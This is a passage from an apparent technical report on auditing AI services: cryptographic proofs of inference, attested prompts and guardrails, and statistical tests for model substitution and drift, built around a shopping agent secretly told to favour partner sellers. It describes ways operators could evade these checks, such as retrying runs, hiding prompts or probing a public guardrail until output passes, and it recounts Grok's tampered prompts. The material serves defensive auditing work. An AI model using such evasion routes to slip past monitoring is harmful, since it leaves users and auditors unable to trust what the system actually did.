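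The same formula applies to sampling within one computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to every intermediate value in a Merkle tree. The verifier starts at a random output value, asks for the values that produced it, and follows a random path back to the input. This cuts the provider's extra work from minutes to milliseconds. Anchuri and colleagues tried to fool the method on Llama-2-7B and an image classifier, with techniques such as reconstructing plausible intermediate values, but it detected every attempt.

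The security argument concerns models that behave differently enough for their intermediate values to diverge, so it fits the case of a provider who swaps in a cheaper model. It is less clear that the method would catch a provider who slightly adjusted the weights to make the model favor one brand of headphones a little, since the altered model would behave almost identically on everything else.

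*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher, combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. The provider runs its ordinary floating-point model, then proves randomly chosen blocks of the computation. Each block only has to match a reference calculation within a margin for rounding, so an honest provider doesn't need an integer copy of its model.

A check needs many more samples when the provider computes its own challenges by hashing, because the provider can retry in private until it passes. With 1% of the computation falsified, passing a 300-sample check takes about 20 attempts on average. Song therefore assumes up to 2⁶⁴ attempts and requires the chance that any of them succeeds to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰. Catching a provider that falsifies at least half of the computation then takes 105 samples from each of three pools. At a threshold of 10%, it takes 691 from each and 6.6 times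 as much work to prove. By the same arithmetic, a threshold of 1% would need more than 7,200 from each. Far fewer samples are enough if an outside party supplies the random seed after the provider has committed.

Song's default threshold is 50%, so a provider could falsify just under half of the work on every response and still be within the rules. Song argues that the common ways of saving money make much more of the work wrong. For example, routing a request to a cheaper model makes almost all of the blocks wrong. This argument is reasonable if the provider wants to cut costs, but a disloyal provider may want to change only the word "A" to "B", and the guarantee doesn't cover a few altered tokens. Song also concedes that there are unusual ways to cheat. In an 80-layer model, a provider could blank out the earlier text above the sixth layer, skip 92% of the computation on that text, and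 have only about 4% of the work count as wrong.

Song's proofs still take a lot of computing time to produce, even with sampling. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with fewer than a billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time. FlashProve needs 58 seconds for a proof about a model with 17 billion active parameters. However, Song's proofs are less than half the size of FlashProve's, and an ordinary processor verifies one in about ten milliseconds.

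### Running the model again

The most obvious check is to run the same weights on the same input and compare the answers. This takes about as much compute as the original inference, so re-running one request in a hundred adds about 1% to the total. Anyone with enough hardware can run this check on an open-weight model.

Song observes that an ordinary customer of a closed model lacks the weights, the full text that the model received and the sampling seed, all of which are needed to re-run the computation. The provider would have to give them to an auditor it trusts not to leak them, and the user would have to accept that the auditor reads the conversation. After the November breaches, neither the provider nor the user has much reason to want another company to hold their secrets.

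Rounding is also a problem for re-running, because the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU adds up thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the software and on how many other customers' requests it is processing in the same batch.

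Usually the difference is too small to matter. But if headphone pairs A and B have nearly equal scores, the difference can reverse their order, and every later token may then change too, because the model builds on what it has already written. An honest provider and an honest auditor can end up with recommendations for different headphones. An auditor that insists on identical text will accuse honest providers, but tolerating differences lets a dishonest provider hide small changes among them.

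Auditors can reduce the problem by comparing the model's internal values instead of its words. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider send a compact hash of these values, designed to tolerate the small rounding differences between honest runs. A related method, Activation-DiFR, reduces the values to short fingerprints. MATS, the research fellowship programme behind it, reports that the method needs just two output tokens to almost perfectly separate honest models from those whose weights have been compressed to four bits. However, four-bit compression disturbs every layer, so it is about the easiest kind of change to detect. As with Anchuri and colleagues' method, a small change in brand preference would presumably be much harder to detect.

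The alternative is to remove the randomness. Engineers can write kernels, the small programs that carry out a GPU's operations, to be deterministic, so that they always add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. This used to require a fairly large amount of extra computing. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, lost about 20% of its throughput with such kernels in 2025, which means about 25% more computing for the same work. It has also reported an overhead of 5% on training runs, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek describes the overhead in its own systems as minimal. Unlike re-running a sample, deterministic kernels add computing to every request the provider serves. Even so, using them and re-running a 1% sample would together require between 6% and 26% more computing, compared with about 7,000% more for proving everything with FlashProve.

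Determinism also lets a referee settle disputes with little computation. In refereed delegation, two competing servers run the same computation. If their answers differ, the referee asks both for a value from the middle of the computation. If those values match, the dispute lies in the second half; otherwise, it lies in the first. Repeating this narrows a billion steps to one in about 30 rounds, and the referee then runs that step. The method needs at least one honest server, and both servers need the model's weights. The provider of a leading closed model would have to give its weights to a competitor, so refereed delegation is realistic mainly for open models.

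### What a valid proof leaves open

Even if the buyer received a flawless proof for every call to the model, Pair B could still be the wrong choice for several reasons that the proofs would not show.

The provider might run the model several times and prove only the run it prefers. If the model picks pair B one time in ten, a provider that runs it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one order for B, which it can then prove. Sable prevents this by deriving the seed from a random number that the client supplies. Song's system uses numbers from both the client and the provider, but its guarantee doesn't cover a provider that keeps trying new values of its own. FlashProve avoids the problem in its default setting because greedy decoding involves no random sampling.

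A provider could also cut a reply short. Suppose the model wrote, "I recommend pair B at $139. Pair A costs $119 and would suit you better if you travel," and the provider sent only the first sentence. Solberg notes that FlashProve would accept this as a shorter reply, whereas Sable also proves that the model had finished.

The tool results may be false even when the proof is valid, because the proof takes the text of the shop's listings as given. If the harness deletes pair A from the list or raises its price to $159, the committed model will correctly prefer pair B, and the proof will still be valid. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool results from the guarantee. A proof of inference can't fix this because the shop's actual prices aren't part of the computation. A listing signed by the shop would help, as would an attested harness that passes listings on unchanged. The harness is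 ordinary software and small compared with the model, so a TEE may be better used for the harness than for the model.

Undisclosed inputs are harder to deal with. In a shopping app, the deployer has the input, and the buyer can't check a FlashProve proof without it. If the deployer shows the buyer the full input, the buyer can also look for an instruction to favour a partner. But Song stresses that a proof concerns a computation that the provider possesses, and doesn't establish which machine did what. The deployer could have placed the order after a run with a biased prompt, then found an innocent-looking input that leads the committed model to the same answer, and given the buyer a genuine proof for that input. Shopping agents respond strongly to the order of search results, so shuffling the list a few times might be enough to find one.

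To rule this out, the deployer would have to commit to the complete input before the model runs, and the proof would have to refer to that commitment. Song's design partly does this by including the provider's hidden prompts in the same commitment as the weights. The user can then tell that the provider hasn't changed those prompts since it published the commitment, but still doesn't know what they contain.

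## Fixed and disclosed instructions

Song's commitment shows a user that the provider's hidden prompts have not changed, but an unchanged prompt can still be biased. To know which instructions an agent follows, the user has to see them, or at least learn something about them, and also needs evidence that the agent received no others. That evidence is hard to get because the system prompt is only one of several places where someone can put an instruction.

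### Where instructions enter

In each round of the headphones purchase, the harness and the provider assemble the text that the model receives:

*x = T(S₁, S₂, D, M, U, o, I)*

*T* is the template, which arranges the parts and marks who wrote each one. *S₁* is the provider's prompt, *S₂* the deployer's prompt and *D* the tool descriptions. As before, *M* is the memory, *U* the user's message and *o* the tool results, which here include any other text the agent retrieves. *I* is whatever the provider or deployer inserts for one particular request. After the model answers, an output filter can still change the answer. Each of these could favour a partner:

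| Part | Who writes it | How it could favour a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's prompt | The provider | A default rule to suggest the provider's own services |
| Deployer's prompt | The deployer | "Prefer partner sellers" |
| Template | Usually the provider | It presents a seller's text as the deployer's instructions |
| Tool descriptions | The deployer, or the company behind the tool | "Partner listings are more reliable" |
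| Memory | The harness | A note that the buyer likes the partner's brand |
| Retrieved text | The shop, or any website | A product page that contains an order to the model |
| Insertions | The provider or deployer | A reminder added only to orders above $100 |
| Output filter | The provider or deployer | It deletes mentions of cheaper rivals |

A provider's text can reach the model even when the deployer supplies its own prompt. The software developer Simon Willison tested this in August 2025 (*55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*). He asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, the interface that deployers use, with a system prompt that only told the model to speak French. It gave the right date in French, so OpenAI had presumably added the date itself. The addition is harmless, but a deployer who published its entire prompt would not have disclosed it.

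Tool descriptions can be the longest part of a system prompt. In *Claude's System Prompt*, Breunig (2025) counted 16,739 words in the prompt of Anthropic's Claude chatbot, compared with 2,218 for o4-mini in ChatGPT. The largest component of Claude's prompt was its tool definitions, which came from MCP servers. These are programs that connect a model to outside services. In a shopping app, a shop could run such a server and write the tool description itself. Providers also commonly insert instructions during a conversation. For example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a feature that adds instructions at the end of a turn to keep the model working towards a goal.

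A hash of the deployer's prompt therefore fixes only one of the seven inputs to the template. The deployer and provider could also publish hashes of the template, the provider's prompt and the tool descriptions, since these change fairly rarely. But they can't publish hashes of memory, search results or insertions in advance, because these differ between requests. To fix them, a company has to fix the program that produces them or commit to the assembled text for each request.

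### What published prompts have revealed

Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude chat apps since August 2024. Its *System Prompts* gives dated entries for each model and notes that the updates don't apply to the API. A buyer therefore couldn't learn anything from these prompts about a shopping agent that another company built on Claude.

Outsiders can learn a fair amount by comparing versions of a system prompt. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found a much longer section on child safety and a new instruction to attempt a task when minor details are missing, rather than ask about them first. The second change could matter to shoppers because an agent's questions affect which product it picks, as Li found with simulated headphone buyers.

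The published text leaves out the tool descriptions. Willison asked Claude for a list of its tools and got 23, including one named "recommend_claude_apps". Judging by the name, its description influences when Claude suggests Anthropic's own products. A user checking whether the agent is loyal would have good reason to read that description.

xAI began publishing its prompts after someone tampered with one. Early on 14 May 2025, an unauthorised change directed Grok's reply bot on X to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok then kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change had got round xAI's review process. xAI promised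 stricter checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and said it would publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

Within two months it became clear that the published prompts were incomplete. On 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of the bot and accidentally added a set of old instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) pointed to a line that xAI had recently added to the public prompt, telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI later blamed other instructions instead, and Willison noted that one of them appeared nowhere in the published history.

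One of the instructions xAI blamed was "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", according to the xAI explanation reproduced in Willison (2025). xAI found that in some threads this instruction led Grok to reinforce whatever users had already posted, including hate speech. Even if xAI had published the instruction, a reviewer would probably have approved it.

Willison also criticised xAI for updating the public prompts by hand. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed updates to several other projects that month, but none to the prompts since 18 November 2025. The public copies were probably out of date, though the prompts in use may not have changed in those ten months.

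Most other large developers publish less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no transparency about the system prompts of leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or three Chinese companies. It also quotes the EU's code of practice, which requires developers who sign it to provide the system prompt in a report on the model. This requirement wouldn't cover a prompt that a shopping company writes for itself.

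### One added line, checked four ways

Suppose the deployer publishes a template and a prompt, along with a hash of each. The template consists of a marker that opens the system's turn, the prompt, a marker that opens the user's turn, and the user's message. The prompt reads, "Recommend the product that best fits the buyer's request and budget." Leaving tools and memory aside, the buyer's phone could make these checks:

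1. It hashes the template and compares the result with the published hash.
2. It does the same for the prompt.
3. It fills in the template with the prompt and the message "Buy the best over-ear headphones under $150", which gives the expected text *x′*.
4. It compares *x′* with *x*, the text that the model actually received.

Now the deployer adds "Prefer partner sellers" to the running prompt without changing the published files. The first three steps still succeed because they use only those files. The fourth step would expose the extra line, but the phone can't perform that step without evidence of *x*.

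If the deployer had published the prompt without hashes, the buyer would have no such evidence, and the deployer could edit the page later and deny having changed it. A published hash prevents that denial if someone kept a copy of the hash, and it lets two buyers confirm that they saw the same prompt. Neither method shows what the model received, so both miss the added line.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to supply the missing evidence without changing the provider's systems. The deployer publishes a hash of a document that lists the agent's model, its tools, the code that builds its requests and the keys for checking it. A notary then joins the encrypted connection between the deployer and the provider. It can't read the conversation, but it signs a commitment to it, and the deployer can later reveal chosen parts. Requests typically take less than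 three times as long as without the notary.

If the deployer reveals the whole request, the phone can complete the fourth step and find the added line. But the method also allows the deployer to hide the prompt, which may contain the line. The user also has to trust the notary and the provider, and the transcript doesn't show what the provider adds after the request arrives.

The deployer can also make the added line detectable with an attested image, which puts the template, prompt and harness inside the software that the hardware measures. Changing the prompt then changes the measurement, so the phone can block the request before sending it. This check doesn't require *x*, because the measurement identifies the program that builds *x*.

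With a proof of inference, the phone can use its own *x′* as the public input. The provider can then produce a valid proof only if the committed model would give this answer to *x′*. As in the previous section, the deployer must commit to the input before the model runs, or it could search for an innocent input that gives the same answer.

| Where someone adds the line | Published prompt | Published hash | Attested deployer image | Public input to a proof |
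|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the published prompt itself | Visible | Visible if the deployer reveals the prompt | Visible if the source is public | Visible |
| Only in the running prompt | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| In a tool description fetched after start-up | Missed | Missed | Missed unless the program checks it | Caught |
| At the provider, after the request arrives | Missed | Missed | Missed unless the provider's service is attested too | Caught |
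| In the shop's product page | Missed | Missed | Missed | Visible, but the proof is valid |

The phone needs every tool description and search result to rebuild the full text and get the results in the last column. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves a whole run of an agent, including evidence that each tool result came from an authenticated source. Proving one run of a coding assistant took about 100 seconds and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds, though the paper's main benchmark used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Such a proof would reveal if the harness had added the line to a shop's page, but it would not detect a problem if the shop had written the line itself.

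The last column also applies only if the provider reveals its own prompt. Song's design builds the input from separate segments so that a product page can't imitate the markers that open the system's turn. But it keeps the provider's prompt secret, so if that prompt had always included "prefer partner sellers", every proof would still be valid.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Some deployers will never reveal their prompts. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how they can still prove that a public guardrail ran on each response. A guardrail is a program that screens what an agent receives, does or says. Sahara AI's project page for the paper illustrates the problem with an investment assistant from a fictional company, ALICE. The assistant is advertised as giving neutral, fact-checked advice, but its hidden prompt instructs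 it to encourage people to buy ALICE stock, with exaggerated projections if necessary.

The deployer puts the guardrail in a wrapper program, publishes the source code and loads the program into a TEE on Amazon's cloud, where the hardware measures it. Only then does the deployer load its private agent, which includes the system prompt. The agent can reach a language model only through the wrapper, which applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs. For each response *y*, the hardware signs the measurement together with

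*d = Hash(U, y)*

The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the public code, and recomputes *d*.

The measurement covers the guardrail and its settings, but not the private prompt. The deployer could add "prefer partner sellers" to that prompt between two requests without changing the measurement. In the chatbot that Jin and colleagues built, *d* also leaves out the user's message. An attested answer of "Yes, pair B is the best choice" would therefore pass the check no matter what the user had asked.

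The wrapper also depends on outside services. The agent used GPT-5.1 through an API, and one of the two guardrails, Llama Guard 3, also ran outside the TEE and was accessed through OpenRouter. The attestation shows that the wrapper requested a safety verdict, but the user has to trust the service that supplied it. Jin and colleagues leave the user to decide whether to do so.

They measured the delay on two sets of test questions, one for each guardrail:

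| Step | Ordinary server | Inside the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 safety check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Response in the same test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Response in the same test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

The attestation added 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5 milliseconds. Times varied a lot between questions, so the percentages are rough. The fact check takes 16 seconds even on an ordinary server, so a buyer would notice it far more than the TEE.

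The TEE needed a machine costing $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month. That is 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary machine, which costs $0.0104 an hour. A company with thousands of customers could easily afford it, but a hobbyist might not.

In tests, the checks caught all 10 attempts to run an altered guardrail, all 100 altered attestations and all 100 altered responses. Hashes and signatures catch such changes by design, so these results mainly confirm that the code works. They provide little evidence on whether a deployer could leave the guardrail intact and find a way past it.

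Jin and colleagues acknowledge that danger and warn against advertising the system as proof of safety. In their test, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. Because the guardrail is public, a deployer can also test misleading answers against it in private until one gets through. The private agent could also exploit a flaw in the wrapper to run its own commands inside the TEE. To reduce that risk, Jin and colleagues suggest letting deployers load only text, such as prompts, and no executable code.

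The two guardrails also don't check for favouritism. If an agent told a headphone buyer that "Pair B sounds good and fits your budget", both would allow it, because the statement is safe and may well be true.

In another safeguard shown on the project page, the wrapper puts a public instruction to be factual and balanced before the private prompt. A similar instruction to put the buyer first might help, but it would give the model two conflicting orders. Such an instruction only partly worked in Maier and colleagues' flight tests.

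### Proving something about a secret prompt

A deployer could instead try to prove a fact about the secret prompt itself, and facts about its wording are the easiest to prove. A zero-knowledge proof, or a program in a TEE, could establish that the committed prompt contains none of the names on a list of sellers. Such a proof would be exact but easy to get round. If the deployer's partner is the only shop that offers 45-day returns, the deployer can write "prefer shops with 45-day returns" without naming it.

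For ordinary software, cryptographers can also prove facts about behaviour. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for proving that a secret system meets a public specification of its behaviour over time. The method requires a precise description of the system, either as a graph of states and transitions or as rules that change the state when a condition holds. A simple harness might be described this way, and its deployer could then prove that it never places an order before the buyer confirms. A prompt can't be, because the effect of a sentence such as "use good judgement about sellers" depends on billions of weights.

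To prove something about a prompt's meaning, the deployer would need a judge, such as an agreed public model. It could run the model on the secret prompt inside a TEE, ask whether the prompt favours any seller, and publish the attested answer. If the answer was no, the user would learn that this model had detected no favouritism in this prompt. But the deployer could privately reword a biased prompt until it passed, much as it could practise against a public guardrail. An auditor could make this harder by choosing the questions only after the deployer had committed to the prompt. The deployer could also prove how the agent behaved on test purchases under the secret prompt, though how much this told the user would depend on the quality of the tests.

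A provider can keep a prompt secret and still prove some properties of it. But few of the properties it can prove exactly matter to a buyer, and a claim such as "this prompt favours no seller" would depend on a judge that can make mistakes.

### Secrecy, speed and disclosure

Jin and colleagues reasonably treat prompts as proprietary knowledge, since a good prompt takes work to write and a competitor could copy it in seconds. Published safety rules can also help attackers find the exceptions. However, secrecy offers limited protection because users can often recover hidden prompts by questioning the model. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) recovered prompts from 41 commercial models this way.

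Providers also need to change instructions quickly when a model misbehaves. Changing a prompt is much faster than retraining, and requiring outsiders to approve every change could prolong the harm. But providers can publish a change without delaying it. When xAI wanted to stop Grok 4 from looking up Elon Musk's opinions, it added a line telling the model to rely on independent analysis and posted the change on GitHub.

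Hashing a new prompt takes almost no time, but attested images and proofs are slower to update. Someone has to review the measurement of each new image, and Song's prototype needs a new setup proof whenever the prompt changes. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, that proof took about an hour on a consumer graphics card. A reasonable compromise for urgent changes would be to deploy the new prompt and publish its hash immediately, then release the text a few days later. Users would not know the new instruction in the meantime, but the provider could not later pass off a different text as the one it had hashed.

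The case for secrecy is much weaker for commercial instructions than for fraud-detection rules, which become less useful once fraudsters can read them. Disclosing an instruction such as "Prefer partner sellers" makes it less useful only if buyers object to it, and their objection would be a good reason to disclose it. A deployer could publish every instruction that concerns sellers, products and payment, and keep its safety rules in a separate secret file. The judge would then only have to confirm that the secret file contained nothing about sellers, which is a narrower question than whether a whole prompt is fair.

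Buyers who read the published part would still have to guess how it affects the agent's choices, because models respond very differently to the same prompt, as in Wu and colleagues' flight experiment. So even a buyer who knows every instruction needs to know which model the agent uses.

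## Detecting model changes from outside

A user can look for changes in a model without the provider's help by asking it the same questions at different times and comparing the answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because it responded less to requests to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 got much better at this task.

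*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that these were openly different versions, so the study didn't catch a silent update. The study still showed how much could change behind a product name in three months. But watching for changes by running whole benchmarks is expensive. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Later methods need far fewer tokens.

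### The statistical test

Models choose tokens partly at random, so two different answers to the same question prove nothing. Let *P₀(y | x)* be the probability that the model gives reply *y* to prompt *x* on the first date, and *P₁(y | x)* the same probability later. The test chooses between two hypotheses:

*No change: P₀(y | x) = P₁(y | x) for every prompt and reply*

*Change: P₀(y | x) ≠ P₁(y | x) for at least one prompt and reply*

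The tester collects replies on both dates and computes a distance between the two sets. The tester then shuffles all the replies into two random groups and computes the distance again, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If only five of a thousand shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, a distance that large would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time, and a tester using a 1% threshold would raise an alarm. When nothing has changed, that tester raises a false alarm in about 1% of tests. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real change, which depends on the size of the change and the number of replies.

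*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets up the problem in this form. Its distance measures how often two replies have the same token in the same position. With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against modifications such as compressing or watermarking the model. It also detected fine-tuning (further training) on computer code, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is encouraging for the headphones buyer because it suggests that training a model to favour one brand could also shift its answers on unrelated subjects.

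The same test can detect either substitution or drift, depending on what the tester compares an endpoint's replies with. To detect substitution, where a host or gateway serves a different model from the one it advertises, the tester compares them with replies from the official service or from a trusted copy of the weights. To detect drift, the tester compares them with the endpoint's own earlier replies. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, stress that drift can occur even when the provider believes it is still serving the same model, because it may have changed only a filter or the serving software.

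Providers intend some model names to point to new releases over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. A deployer using that name would have changed models repeatedly without editing its own code.

### Tracking log-probabilities

Some endpoints return log-probabilities with the reply. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the few most likely tokens, and they carry much more information than the reply itself. If an update lowers the probability of the first word "Hello" from 60% to 58%, a tester who sees only replies would need roughly 9,500 from before the update and 9,500 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. The log-probability shows the change directly, falling from −0.511 to −0.545.

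The numbers fluctuate a little between identical requests, because of the rounding effects that also make it hard to re-run a model exactly. Chauvin and colleagues therefore send the single letter "x" several times, ask for one token each time, and average the log-probabilities. If *āᵢ* is the average for token *i* on the first date, *b̄ᵢ* is the average on the second, and the replies contain *n* different tokens, the distance is:

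*D = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|*

In tests on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models, the method reliably detected a single step of fine-tuning on one example. Across all the alterations, it scored a changed model above an unchanged one 91.5% of the time. Gao and colleagues' test did so 67.0% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. At GPT-4.1's prices, testing an endpoint every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with this method and $146 with Gao and colleagues' test.

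The method was worse at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In one model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Someone who used LoRA to add a slight brand preference might therefore escape detection, although longer training would presumably be detectable.

The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic among the providers that returned none in March 2025. It also notes that several providers restricted related features after researchers used them to reconstruct models' full output probabilities.

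### Detecting changes from replies alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes a later method that avoids this obstacle. At temperature zero, a model should always pick its most likely token, so most prompts give the same first token before and after a small update. The method instead uses prompts that leave two tokens almost exactly tied, which the paper calls border inputs. Tiny rounding differences decide between the two tokens, so the output can vary when the prompt is repeated. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

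The tester finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. The researchers found at least one border input for 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 endpoints with up to five border inputs each, sending each input three times per test.

One border input isn't enough because an intact tie can look broken by chance. If two tokens are still equally likely, three draws will all give the same token a quarter of the time. With five border inputs and three draws from each, all five intact ties will look broken in only one of 1,024 tests on average. The researchers' test averages a distance over the prompts instead of requiring them all to agree, but it benefits from several prompts for the same reason.

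On altered copies of nine open-weight models, the method scored a changed model above an unchanged one about 90% of the time, and hourly tests cost $2.20 a year. At the same price, the best other method that used only replies did so 61% of the time. Almost any deployer can therefore afford continuous monitoring, even of models that don't return log-probabilities.

### Telling substitution from honest variation

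Tests for model substitution need a reference for the advertised model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use the official endpoint as that reference, so their test also works for closed models. They ask a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. With five such questions and 250 requests, the test detected substitutions at high rates across 240 pairings of 16 models. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced.

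*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead tests a model with questions about facts at the edge of its knowledge, where it may repeat the same wrong answer. The method caught all 155 substitutions they tried and raised no alarm in 16 comparisons of an endpoint with itself. Auditing an endpoint advertised as GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

Subtle substitutions are harder to catch. When Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell models apart from their 8-bit compressed versions, the classifiers did no better than guessing.

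Honest hosts also serve the same model in different ways. They choose different temperatures, penalise repeated words or add a default system prompt, and Miao and colleagues found that such settings can trigger an alarm when the model is unchanged. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test to allow for this. The tester runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each reply is to it:

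*z = Σₜ(sₜ − hₜ) / √(Σₜ vₜ)*

Here *sₜ* is the surprisal of the token at position *t*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it. The claimed model's probabilities also determine the mean *hₜ* and variance *vₜ* of the surprisal at that position. A typical reply from the claimed model scores near zero, while a reply from another model may contain several words that the claimed model would rarely choose.

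An unusual temperature shifts all the scores together, so the tester first finds the temperature that brings their sum closest to zero. The tester then counts the unusual replies, which are those that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the tester runs the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each one, the tester finds a count of unusual replies that no more than 5% of simulated honest audits exceed, then uses the largest of these counts as the threshold. In the main tests, this allowed five to eight unusual replies out of 200.

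All 26 endpoints that the researchers had classed as honest passed, with false-alarm rates of at most 6.9%. The researchers relied on the hosts' documentation and a brief check of the temperature setting to class them, so the label is not independent proof of honesty. In simulated audits where a cheaper model wrote 10% of the replies, audits of 200 requests detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

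The exceptions all involved the previous release of the same model. In one setting, with long replies from the developer's own platform, the test's power never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the replies substituted. A silent update may well resemble this case more than it resembles a swap to an unrelated model. The test also requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

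The test raised an alarm for a host that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. An auditor looking only for substitution would want to ignore these alarms, but they could be useful to someone worried about hidden instructions, like the headphones buyer.

### What audits of live services found

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited unofficial resellers, which offer leading models at a discount or in countries where the official service is unavailable. Researchers had used 17 such services in 187 academic papers. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service but about 37% through the three resellers tested. The table includes the paper's identity checks and the results of other audits.

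| Audit | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 endpoints for Llama models, summer 2024 | 11 differed from Meta's published weights |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers | 11 failed an identity check |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 endpoints on six platforms | 7 were inconsistent with their references |
| Chauvin and colleagues, log-probabilities | 189 endpoints, over four months | 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints |
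| Chauvin and colleagues, border inputs | 53 endpoints, 23 days | 8 endpoints changed |

These shares don't show how common dishonesty is, because the auditors chose their endpoints in different ways and an honest host's settings may account for some of the failures. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model's fingerprint is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it or show what the operator intended.

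Changes detected from outside rarely get independent confirmation. Of the eight changes found with border inputs, the hosting company Together AI had announced one, in which it redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Of their 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Anyone can download a fixed copy of such a model, but a host may still serve it differently from one month to the next.

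### Drift under a dated name

Providers offer dated model names so that developers can rely on consistent behaviour. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested one such model, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, in September 2025 and again a year later. The model played an investor and decided how much money to give a start-up. Both rounds used the same 5,400 requests, which differed from one another only in the founder's name, pronouns and university.

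In 2025, the model gave founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than others. A year later, the gap was €12,966. French names had an advantage of 0.30 standard deviations over White American ones in 2025, but this had disappeared by the second round. A joint test of all nine measured effects showed that the pattern had changed (*p* = 0.005), though no single change was significant under the strictest test. A repeat five weeks later gave results close to the second round's, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain the whole shift.

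Facchini hadn't saved the model name that OpenAI returned in the first round, and the outputs aren't enough to tell whether OpenAI changed the serving software or the model itself. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints in 2025, but this doesn't contradict Facchini's findings, because Facchini's comparison ran until September 2026. Chauvin and colleagues also compared each day with the next, so they could have missed a gradual change that a comparison over a year would reveal.

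OpenAI used to supply a more detailed label, "system_fingerprint", to identify the configuration behind each reply. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these labels over two months in 2026, using the same prompt and settings. They received between 37 and 223 different labels for each of the six model names they tested, including the dated ones. A deployer that raised an alarm at every new label would have learned almost nothing about whether the model's behaviour had changed.

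### Seven false alarms a month

Frequent testing creates its own problem. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so hourly tests at the 1% level raise an average of

*720 × 0.01 = 7.2*

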